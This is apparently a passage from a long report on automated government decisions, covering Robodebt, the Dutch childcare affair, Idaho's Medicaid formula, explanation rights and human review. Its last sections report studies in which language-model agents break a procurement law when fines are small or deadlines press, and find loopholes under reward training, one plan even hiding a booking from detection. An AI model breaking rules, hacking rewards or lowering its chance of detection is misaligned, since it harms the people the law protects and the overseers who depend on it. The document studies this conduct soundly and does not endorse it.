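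News reports often give larger totals. The New Daily reported a cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include debts the government cancelled before collecting them. The refunds, the two settlements and the associated legal and administrative costs come to about A$1.4 billion.

Dicey thought that officials should answer personally for breaking the law. Taxpayers have paid for Robodebt, but the royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), finds that two of them, both officials, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report finds no corrupt conduct by the other four. The commission did not refer the two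 officials to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made to investigators.

### The Dutch benefits affair

In Australia the government avoided a ruling. In the Netherlands the courts did rule, and for years they ruled for the tax authority.

Dutch parents received childcare allowance as an advance. The authority barely checked their applications and worked out afterwards what they were entitled to. After a criminal gang's fraud came to light in 2013, the authority became much stricter. Smuha quotes the statutory rule, under which a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery" if a revision showed that she had received too much. The authority took this to mean that a parent who had acted in good faith but could not prove some of the childcare hours or part of her own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance.

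Suppose a parent received €9,000 and can document nine-tenths of the contribution she had to make herself. Under a proportionate rule she might have to repay €900, but the authority asked for the full €9,000.

The statute's wording did not compel this result. "The entire amount of the recovery" can mean all of the overpayment, without specifying how much was overpaid. But the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's reading until October 2019. It then reinterpreted the same statute as allowing the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount, and has since acknowledged that it kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

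Software played a smaller part in this than in Robodebt. The tax authority used a learned model to score applications by risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced whose applications officials checked, but the legal rule determined how much a parent lost if her papers were incomplete.

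The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but many parents with larger losses waited years for an assessment.

### Michigan, SyRI and the length of the delays

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It searched claims for discrepancies, sent claimants questionnaires and could find fraud without any human decision, for example when a claimant did not reply. In 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court, the agency stopped letting the computer make such findings alone. It later reviewed more than 22,000 of them and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong. Litigation about damages took much longer, and the Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that claimants could seek money from the state for the violation of their constitutional rights.

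SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Civil rights organisations challenged the legislation behind it, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the risk model had not been disclosed, the court could not check the government's claim that the system did not learn from data by itself. The court held that the legislation was unlawful however the model worked, because it allowed so much intrusion with so little transparency.

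| Scheme | Method | Start | Halt | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Coded rules | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | Government conceded during a court case |
| All-or-nothing recovery (Netherlands) | Officials' reading of a statute; a learned model helped to select files | 2013, when enforcement became stricter | October 2019 | About 6 years | Highest administrative court changed its interpretation |
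| MiDAS (Michigan) | Coded rules | October 2013 | August 2015 | Just under 2 years | Agency stopped during a court case |
| SyRI (Netherlands) | Not disclosed | 2014 | February 2020 | 5 to 6 years | Court ruling |

The starting dates are not strictly comparable. Robodebt, for instance, lasted a little over three years if counted from its full launch in September 2016. The table also includes only schemes that ended. The delay for an unlawful scheme that nobody has yet exposed will be longer than the scheme's present age, so these four cases probably make the courts look quicker than they are.

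The delay also matters more when a scheme works fast. When the department did 20,000 manual reviews a year, an unlawful practice would have taken four years to reach 80,000 people. When Robodebt was sending 20,000 letters a week, it reached that many in four weeks. The department did not keep up this pace, and not every letter led to a debt. But within about four months of the full launch, nearly 100,000 people had debts based on averaging. Even an unusually quick court would hardly have finished hearing the first case by then.

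### Would a learned model be harder to stop?

Robodebt and MiDAS ran on coded rules, and people could see what was wrong with averaging incomes without access to the software. The Australian Council of Social Service explained the error to the minister in December 2016, three months after the full launch. An error in a learned model's weights would probably take longer to find. If a model only selects people for investigation, they may also never learn that software was involved, and so may never complain.

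The institutional obstacles, though, had little to do with the type of software. An authority can leave legal advice in draft, mislead an ombudsman or settle cases that threaten the scheme just as easily when it uses a neural network. It seems reasonable to expect the same delays with learned models, plus the time it takes to find the fault.

Litigation can expose faults in a model that nobody wrote by hand. Idaho used a statistical formula, estimated from data, to set care budgets for disabled adults. When it cut many people's budgets, they brought a class action, and Smuha recounts some absurd results that the case brought to light. A further neurological impairment lowered a person's budget by $8,095, and a need for help with eating lowered it by $5,715. But Idaho's formula gave each factor a single number, so an expert could see at once that some had the wrong sign. A large neural network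 has no single number for each factor, and whether people can contest its decisions at all is a separate question.

SyRI suggests that claimants can also win without finding the error, if a court may treat secrecy itself as a reason to strike a system down. The argument worked because the European Convention requires the state to justify an intrusion into private life. It might not work where judges defer to an agency's expertise.

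None of the four schemes involved an optimising system that chose its own actions, such as an agent told to recover as much money as possible. Such an agent could change its methods from week to week, so a court might rule against one method after the agent had switched to another.

### Is existing law enough?

On the substance of the law, the record favours people who think the rule of law still constrains automated power. Robodebt was already unlawful under the Social Security Act, which required the use of actual fortnightly income, and the government's own lawyers noticed the problem before the scheme began. The Dutch court also found a fairer rule in an existing statute. Judges have long known how to deal with officials who substitute a convenient number for the assessment the law requires. Smuha describes an asylum case, involving no algorithm, in which the authorities rejected an applicant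 by comparing the number of casualties in his region with its population. The EU's Court of Justice held that a single ratio could not replace a full assessment of his situation.

The law did much worse at constraining anyone in time. For more than four years, the Australian government exercised a power over several hundred thousand people that no statute gave it. It lost repeatedly before its own tribunal and carried on. The government later repaid the money, but by then some people had gone without food, and Justice Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected with the debts. The full truth came out only because an election brought in a government that was willing to investigate its predecessor. A defender of existing law can fairly reply that these were failures of honesty and procedure, which Parliament can correct without changing what the law says about automated decisions.

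In its response to the Robodebt royal commission, the Australian Government agreed that checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before a court did, and accepted the recommendations fully or in principle. Parliament has replaced the tribunal with a new one that must publish decisions involving significant conclusions of law and report systemic problems to ministers. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and can refer an important issue to a senior panel whose decisions other members must usually take into account. Kyrou believes the new tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That would have been a great improvement, though too late for the first 100,000 people. He also acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

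Other reforms have been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear route to review, and a body with the power to audit such systems. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* reports the Australian Council of Social Service's complaint that the government had not carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026, Kate Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, was still calling for a legislated framework. An audit body seems the most valuable of these proposals, because it could examine a system without waiting for a claimant who understood what had happened to her and could afford to sue.

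The four schemes are known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how well courts usually do. A public register of automated schemes would allow a better test if it recorded when each scheme started, when someone first challenged its legality and how many people it had affected before an authoritative ruling. Researchers could then compare the delays with those for unlawful practices that officials carried out by hand. If courts took equally long in both cases, automation would still have increased the harm by making the schemes faster, but it would not have weakened the courts. The new Australian tribunal will also provide evidence when it first decides that an automated scheme is unlawful and the agency would prefer that the decision were not publicised.

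## Whether people can contest a decision that no one can explain

In July 2011, Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and sent them notices that did not explain the cuts. The money came from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and paid for support that let them live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The department refused to disclose its budget formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case history by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the claimants. The claimants sued in January 2012. The formula was about as simple as a learned model can be, so if they struggled to contest it, people facing a more complex model will probably struggle more.

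### How the formula set a budget

An assessor visited each client, filled in a form of about six pages on her needs and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of one claimant's calculation:

- starting sum: $24,476.75
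- after the adjustment for age: 24,476.75 − 3,190.68 = $21,286.07
- after the adjustment for living situation: 21,286.07 + 8,881.87 = $30,167.94

Further answers then moved the total up or down. The claimants complained that the starting sum had previously been $54,965, Courthouse News reported.

The department's analysts calculated the amounts using regression, a statistical method that finds the starting sum and adjustments that together come closest to past spending. No official had decided what each need should cost. The regression produced deductions of $8,095 for a further neurological impairment, $5,715 for help with eating and $4,201 for total support with laundry. The legal scholar David Restrepo Amariles, whom Smuha quotes, thinks the likely cause was multicollinearity, meaning that some needs occur together so often that the regression cannot separate their effects.

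An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the form asks only about dressing and eating. Past clients who needed help with neither cost $20,000 a year on average, and those who needed help with both cost $40,000. Nobody needed help with eating alone. Five clients needed help only with dressing, but they cost $46,000 each because they also needed someone at night, which the form did not record. The regression reproduces all three averages with this formula:

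budget = 20,000 + 26,000 × (help with dressing) − 6,000 × (help with eating)

A woman who already needs help with dressing and then becomes unable to feed herself would lose $6,000. The formula fits the old records perfectly, but the $6,000 is not the cost of anything. Judge Lynn Winmill, who heard the Idaho case, described each adjustment as what Medicaid would pay towards a need, and assumed that "total support" would bring in more than "assistance". Regression does not guarantee that it will, although most people would read the form the same way.

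### What it took to challenge the formula

The claimants had to sue to learn how the department had built the formula. The analysts had started with 3,512 client records from 2009 and 2010 but discarded most of them because of errors, including a $24 million budget for one client, leaving only 733 that their software could use. The department argued that 733 records were still an adequate sample, but Winmill answered that so many known errors were a sign of unknown ones and of poor quality control.

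The department estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10 and 15 per cent of its about 3,600 clients, or some 360 to 540 people. That is at least twice the 5 per cent error rate that Coglianese and Lehr thought American courts would probably accept. The department had never counted how many budgets were too low. One manager testified that the department had intended to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

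Staff could once reconsider a budget by hand, and they raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered, but the department abolished the procedure. Clients presumably asked for reconsideration mainly when a budget was far too low, so probably much less than 62 per cent of all budgets were wrong.

The appeal that remained was hard to use. A manager could raise a budget only if the client's "health and safety" required it, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. Hildebrandt values open wording because it gives claimants something to argue about, but the manager gave no reasons for refusing, so clients had to guess how she interpreted the phrase. The hearing officer above her could send a case back but not change a budget. Almost 39 per cent of clients had no legal guardian, and one coordinator testified that none of her clients could have managed an appeal without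 help.

Even a client who had the formula could not check the scores that went into it. Assessors worked out some of the scores in a 20-page booklet and copied them onto worksheets by hand. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Because the booklet's publisher wanted to protect its copyright, the department would not let clients use it as evidence, which made a paper questionnaire as much of an obstacle as the software.

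In March 2016, Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in violation of due process. He gave the department 90 days to produce plans to:

- improve the formula and test it regularly;
- let clients see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal;
- define "health and safety" and say what evidence would satisfy it;
- find a competent person who would commit to helping each client before the department confirmed a cut.

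Under a partial settlement, the department also agreed to let clients and the public inspect the formula.

Winmill wanted the notices to tell clients which answers had changed since the previous year and how the assessor knew, but he did not ask for a reason behind each adjustment. Such a notice would have told a woman who had begun to need help with eating that her answer had changed, but not why a greater need had cost her $5,715. She would have had to study the formula to find out, probably with an expert. The judge ordered the department to pay about $400,000 for the claimants' legal work up to that point, partly because they could not have won without investigating the formula. Few people could spend that much to recover a few thousand dollars a year, which is why the class action mattered.

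### Ten years without a replacement

The claimants kept most of what they had fought for. An early injunction restored their budgets to the level before July 2011. A settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017 let them keep those budgets, where they were higher, until the department had a new formula.

Replacing the formula went badly. The department chose a new assessment whose publisher would not let clients read the manual. In 2023, a magistrate judge ruled that clients who appealed must be able to see it (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*), and the publisher then refused to keep working with Idaho. In March 2025, Winmill held the department in contempt, mainly because it had decided on its own to postpone the change. His second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), accepts that the department's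 choice of assessment was reasonable. The claimants' own lawyers had sat on the group that compared the options, and apparently nobody had asked whether the manual could be public.

The department was "back to square one" in January 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The department recommended another assessment the next month. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that legislators then cut care providers' pay by $21.8 million. Some legislators argued that an earlier pay rise had been meant for the new budget system, which never arrived. One provider warned that the cuts would force some firms to close, so people who won the lawsuit may lose services anyway.

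### Whether there is a decision to contest

The Idaho claimants at least had a notice stating a figure, and the department admitted setting it. Other people have gone to court and found that, legally, no one had made a decision.

In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian tax case, a letter from the tax office offered to accept A$839,115.43 by a certain date and stated that this included interest. The taxpayer paid on time, but the office later demanded more interest. An officer had generated the letter by typing details into a template system. The majority found no decision in the letter because the officer had never made up his mind to waive any interest.

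If a court applied the majority's requirement of a mental process to a fully automated system, there might be no decision to review. In some fields, such as social security, the Australian Parliament has avoided this problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Justice Kerr's more flexible idea of a decision would protect people where Parliament has not done so.

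In Europe, people have had difficulty establishing who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

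The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The duties then fall on the company that understands the model. But it may be hard to prove how strongly a bank or benefits office relied on a score, particularly if its staff say they also considered other things.

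### What an explanation has to contain

The same court ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it actually used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. One way might be to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

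That kind of explanation would have helped in Idaho, where a client who read "your budget would be $5,715 higher if you did not need help with eating" would have known immediately, without any statistics, that something was wrong. Such explanations are less useful when a model has thousands of inputs, because many of them may be true and the company chooses which to disclose. A court would also still have to decide whether the difference is lawful.

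Austrian law had generally let companies withhold information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected any such blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Winmill had proposed something similar for the booklet, with access limited to the relevant pages under a court order. Idaho's later experience suggests that a supplier may prefer to withdraw rather than disclose, so an authority should settle what it can disclose before signing the contract.

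Public bodies may have even more to lose from opacity than claimants do. In English judicial review they owe a duty of candour, which means giving the court everything relevant to how they made a decision. Sales points out that officials who cannot interpret a model may be unable to comply with this duty or defend the decision. A court that applied the duty strictly could rule against the public body for failing to comply, and claimants would not have to explain the model themselves.

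### The rights in force in 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. The word "solely" weakens the article, because an organisation may escape it by having an employee approve each decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed wording that would make it easier to claim that automation is necessary for a contract.

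The EU's AI Act covers some of what Article 22 misses. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if it was based on the output of a listed "high-risk" system, even if a person made the decision. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or score people's credit. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not give them a right to have the decision changed. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override them and stay aware of their own tendency to trust the output too much.

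These safeguards were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is less clear whether the amending law also postponed Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter of the Act but relies on the same definition of a high-risk system.

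Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a British authority could not easily copy Idaho's formula. The Act treats a decision as automated when no person was meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, which gives the government some control over when its own systems need these safeguards.

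### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

All these laws rely heavily on a person to check the system's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. The Polish unemployment system fits this description. Counsellors could change the profile the computer assigned, but the NGO Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

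Several later studies support Green. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the rest did better.

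*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than to follow the same advice from a human expert. Replacing the software with a human adviser might therefore leave the reviewer just as passive.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This happened mainly when the AI alone outperformed the person alone, which is a reason to doubt that human review will remain a safeguard as models improve. However, most of the systems tested were much less capable than current ones, and the experiments measured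 accuracy, not whether a decision had a lawful reason.

The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault that, for a time, caused the child welfare model in Allegheny County to show staff some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the families, so they were not judging the score by itself.

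Idaho's abolished reconsideration procedure had the same advantage, because someone looked at a particular client's budget after the formula had produced it and could raise it. An official who approves hundreds of scores a day, seeing only the score, is in a much worse position. Rights to human review are therefore likely to help most when the reviewer hears from the affected person and can change the result. An agency could check whether its reviewers do more than sign off on the system's results by publishing how often they overrule it and how often an appeal then proves them right.

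### Whether a correct answer is enough

Volokh, an American law professor, would in principle let AI replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. He thinks we should assess the result rather than the process. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, replies that a ruling can match the law exactly and still fall short of what the rule of law requires. He is writing about machines that replace appeal judges, and he deliberately uses a narrow idea of the rule of law, close to Fuller's, because machines have the best chance of meeting it.

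He begins by distinguishing conforming to a rule from being guided by it. Researchers trained one model to tell wolves from huskies and found that it was relying on snow in the background of the pictures. The model may have been right nearly every time, but for a bad reason. The system Lex Machina uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms to predict the results of American patent cases, apparently better than patent lawyers can. A judge who ruled against an inventor because her law firm usually loses would not be applying patent law, even if the inventor deserved to lose.

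A second program could write a proper legal opinion for each result. Tasioulas calls this "fool's gold", because the reasons in the opinion would have played no part in producing the result. The losing party could not be sure whether the decision followed from the law or only happened to agree with it.

Coded rules might meet that objection, since the legal rule does produce the result. Tasioulas thinks they would still lack what he calls answerability. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to a particular ruling, and she can be asked to defend both. In his view, software cannot make such commitments because it cannot consider whether it ought to follow the law at all. The people who design and deploy it answer for it only in a general way to everyone it affects, so no one answers to a particular person for the decision in their case.

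Defenders of algorithms reply that human reasoning is opaque too, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms are in some respects less so. Psychologists have had evidence for doubting people's explanations of themselves since Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which collected experiments in which people confidently gave mistaken reasons for their own behaviour. Judges probably do the same. In the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5 per cent of randomly assigned applicants and another 88 per cent. Both presumably gave legal reasons, but the law can hardly account for the difference.

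Tasioulas answers that the kind of explanation matters, not just whether one exists. A statistical pattern, however clearly described, is never a legal justification. This seems right, but it doesn't support his demand that the stated reasons have caused the decision. Human judges may often fail to meet that demand, and neither they nor anyone else can reliably tell when this happens.

Answerability is a better defence of human judges because it does not depend on their knowing how they reached their decisions. Once a judge has published her reasons, a higher court can reject them, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. An institution could apply some of the same checks to a machine by publishing reasons for its decisions, requiring it to treat like cases alike and allowing appeals to a person. The institution could not supply the personal commitment that Tasioulas values, and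 he leaves open how much that commitment should matter if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

His argument is strongest for trials, where the state passes judgement on someone's conduct. It is weaker for a care budget, which is mostly a calculation. Many human officials would also fail his test. The Idaho manager who refused appeals without giving reasons, for example, was hardly answerable to the clients she turned down. Still, some people care who judges them. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami would herself choose an algorithm over a human judge, but she reports that the offenders she has worked with would rather have the human, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

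## Whether an optimising system treats the law as a limit or as a cost

Appeals and lawsuits deal with unlawful decisions after they happen. How often an AI agent makes such decisions depends partly on how it takes the law into account. People who write an optimisation problem as a formula have to choose whether to include the law as a hard constraint or as a penalty term. For an agent built on a language model, the law is usually a sentence in its instructions or something in its training data, and nobody can tell from reading the sentence whether the agent will treat it as a constraint or a penalty. Researchers have recently begun to test this.

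### Two reasons to obey

In an 1897 lecture, Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, one who "cares only for the material consequences". Holmes thought this view helped lawyers separate a person's legal consequences from his moral duties, though he was not recommending the bad man's attitude. Kolt groups him with John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, who held that having a legal duty simply means facing a sanction for breaking it.

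H. L. A. Hart thought this account left out everyone who accepts the rules. Many drivers stop at a red light on an empty road at night, with no camera in sight. The bad man can predict fines as well as they can, but he has no reason to stop when he expects no penalty. The drivers who stop take what Hart called the internal point of view. They apply the rule to other people too, so they would criticise a driver who went through the light even if she got away with it.

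Proposals for law-following AI depend on agents that at least behave like Hart's drivers. On Holmes's picture, the state would instead have to find sanctions that work on software. Kolt lists some candidates, such as shutting an agent down, banning it from certain activities or confiscating its assets, but doubts that they would be enough. Developers have little reason to build agents that can be sanctioned in ways that lose them business, people may be unable to shut down an agent more capable than they are, and a threat may not affect what the agent does. For now, the owner pays any fine, and the fine influences the agent's choice only if the agent takes the owner's losses into account, as an agent told to save money may well do.

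### When a breach pays

Suppose that a breach gains G, and that with probability p the authorities detect it and impose a fine F. The owner keeps G if nobody notices and ends up with G − F otherwise. On average, the breach is worth:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

An agent that counts only money breaks the law when its gain, G, exceeds the expected fine, pF, where p is the probability of being punished and F is the fine. The economist Gary Becker gave the theory of deterrence roughly this form in 1968. The law enters the agent's calculation as a penalty term, with pF as the price of breaking it.

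Take a purchase on which an unlawful supplier is $2,400 cheaper than a lawful one:

- A fine of $7,200 deters the agent only if 7,200p > 2,400, so the chance of detection must exceed one third.
- A fine of $4,800 deters it only if the chance exceeds one half.
- A fine of $2,400 never makes compliance cheaper. Even if detection were certain, the fine would only cancel the saving.

A legislature that relies on fines has to know roughly what a breach is worth and allow for repeated breaches. If a company makes 100 such purchases, with a fine of $2,400 and a 20 per cent chance of detection on each, it saves $240,000, expects to pay $48,000 in fines and keeps $192,000. A dishonest purchasing manager could make the same calculation, but an agent can make it for every order.

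Besides fining a company, courts can order it to stop, and regulators can withdraw its licence, so a breach can cost it far more than the fine. Public bodies are harder to deter. A fine on a ministry mostly moves money from one public account to another, and the government often has some influence over how closely anyone checks. An agent that treats the law as a cost would therefore be least restrained when working for the state, whose power the rule of law was first meant to bind.

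### Twelve models and an order for toner

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a calculation very close to this one. They set up twelve language models as a purchasing assistant in the chat system of an invented company and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. They instructed the assistant to get good value, and included in its instructions a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, which favoured suppliers with a certificate in environmental management. Two of the five suppliers had the certificate, and the cheaper of these charged $5,200. The cheapest supplier without it charged $2,800, so ignoring the rule saved $2,400. The uncertified suppliers also delivered faster and offered better quality.

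Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule. One version commanded the use of certified suppliers, another neutrally reported that the state had enacted a regulation, and a third described certification as optional. They combined each version with four levels of enforcement and ran every combination 25 times. The models saw the risk described only in words, and the researchers assumed the probabilities below for their own analysis.

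| What the model read | Fine | Assumed probability | Expected fine | Average result of ignoring the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about penalties | None stated | None | None | Saves $2,400 if no penalty follows |
| Unlikely but possible | $2,400 | 20% | $480 | Gains $1,920 |
| Possible | $4,800 | 50% | $2,400 | Breaks even |
| Likely | $7,200 | 80% | $5,760 | Loses $3,360 |

Depending on the model, between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of choices went to a certified supplier. These figures include the runs in which the prompt said certification was optional, so they do not exactly measure obedience to the law.

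The runs with a command are a cleaner test. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When it added the small, unlikely fine, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4, both Google models. With the large, likely fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 per cent. Five models still complied every time when the fine was small, so the effect is not universal, although Okamoto and colleagues describe it as universal in their introduction. With 25 runs per combination, a difference of a few points means little, but a fall of 66 points is too large to be chance.

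If the models were only weighing costs, they should have complied least when the prompt included no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's 2000 study of day-care centres. After the centres introduced a fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. On this reading, Gemini 3 Flash treated the rule as a limit until the prompt included a penalty, which it then treated as a price.

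Holmes's bad man might have behaved the same way, though. When a prompt doesn't mention penalties, a severe one is still possible, so learning that the fine was small and unlikely would have made him bolder. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the models that a breach carries no penalty. The bad man would then always break the rule, whereas a model that breaks rules only when doing so carries a penalty should go back to obeying.

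### Orders, deadlines and admissions

Some results fit neither Holmes nor Hart. In further tests, the neutrally worded prompt included a board policy that put cost first, and five models chose a certified supplier in at most 4 per cent of runs, whatever the fine. With the largest fine, ignoring the rule cost the company $3,360 on average, so Holmes's bad man would have complied to protect its money. These models seem to have put the board's wishes ahead of both the law and the company's interests. Dicey's principle that following orders is no excuse was meant to discourage human subordinates from doing this.

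Deadlines had an even broader effect. When the employee said the order was urgent, the wording was neutral and the fine was small, no model complied in more than 9 per cent of runs, and ten never complied. Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance fell from at least 84 per cent to zero. The deadline does not explain every low rate, because Grok 4.1 Fast had complied in only 8 per cent of such runs without one. The certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver, against two or three days for the others, so urgency also made ignoring the rule more valuable, which raised G in the formula.

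Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Under the same deadline, Qwen returned to 100 per cent compliance, but three models stayed at zero. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure, the instruction raised Grok's compliance by 76 points and that of GLM 4.7 Flash, a Chinese model, by only 7. The same instruction can therefore work almost like a hard constraint in one model and have hardly any effect in another. Neither the models' benchmark scores nor their developers' accounts of their training predicted in which models it would work.

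The models' output usually disclosed their violations. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 choices of an uncertified supplier and found that the output named the regulation in 96 per cent of them, usually with a statement that the rule was being set aside. This would help an investigator, since a message that cites a rule and then recommends breaking it is good evidence that the company could have known. But it can help prevent the violation only if somebody reads the message before the order goes out. The share of violations that did not mention the regulation ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 per cent across models, and was highest for Mistral Small, which was among the most compliant models overall.

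For models like Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers recommend leaving the size of fines out of the instructions. That may help a company with a simple purchasing assistant, but it is a poor long-term solution. The rule of law requires penalties to be public, and an agent that can look up a statute will find the fine there.

The study covers one kind of rule and one simulated company. The assistant only recommended a supplier, and a person would presumably still have placed the order. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, meaning companies can download and run them, and the other two were not their developers' most capable models. The results show that models differ greatly in what makes them ignore a rule, but they provide little evidence about how often the best current agents break the law at work.

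### Loopholes carry no fine

A higher fine does not deter an agent from using a loophole. An agent that stays within the wording of a rule has not breached it, so unless a court looks beyond the wording, the expected fine pF is zero and the agent gains from using the loophole whenever G is positive.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack, to test whether models find loopholes without being asked to. Thirty-two were based on real rules that authorities or companies had amended after someone exploited them. The researchers removed the amendments and gave a model the original rules and a description of how it would score points. The model proposed a plan, and a second model worked out what it would achieve. Training then made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole,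 the researchers added a rule to close it and continued.

The trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the historical loopholes. An untrained copy found 53.75 per cent when the researchers sampled many answers from it, so training on reward added 7.5 percentage points. The model may already have read about some of these loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. On 20 rule systems set in fictional worlds, repeated sampling beat training by 60.6 to 52.1 per cent. On another 20 invented systems, training beat repeated sampling but roughly tied with a method that evolves better plans from earlier ones. The training effect is thus less impressive than the paper's title suggests. It is more striking that an ordinary model proposes so many loopholes when asked only to score well under a set of rules.

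Liu and colleagues also tested penalties directly, multiplying every penalty in the scoring by a factor of up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because a larger penalty does not affect a plan that never incurs one.

In the United States, for example, when a drug's maker sued a generic competitor over a patent, the regulator had to delay approving the competitor's drug for up to 30 months. Makers could use further patents to obtain further delays. Each step was lawful, but together they kept cheaper drugs off the market for longer than Congress had intended, and in 2003 Congress limited makers to one such delay for each generic application. Repeated delays were the first loophole the trained model found in the simulation.

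The line between a loophole and a breach is not always clear. In another simulation, the model planned to buy a cheap air ticket with a connection in the traveller's real destination and to skip the last flight. It also advised against linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account. That advice lowers p, the chance that the airline will notice, as a bad man would try to do, and does not rely on the wording of a rule.

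### How courts answer a loophole

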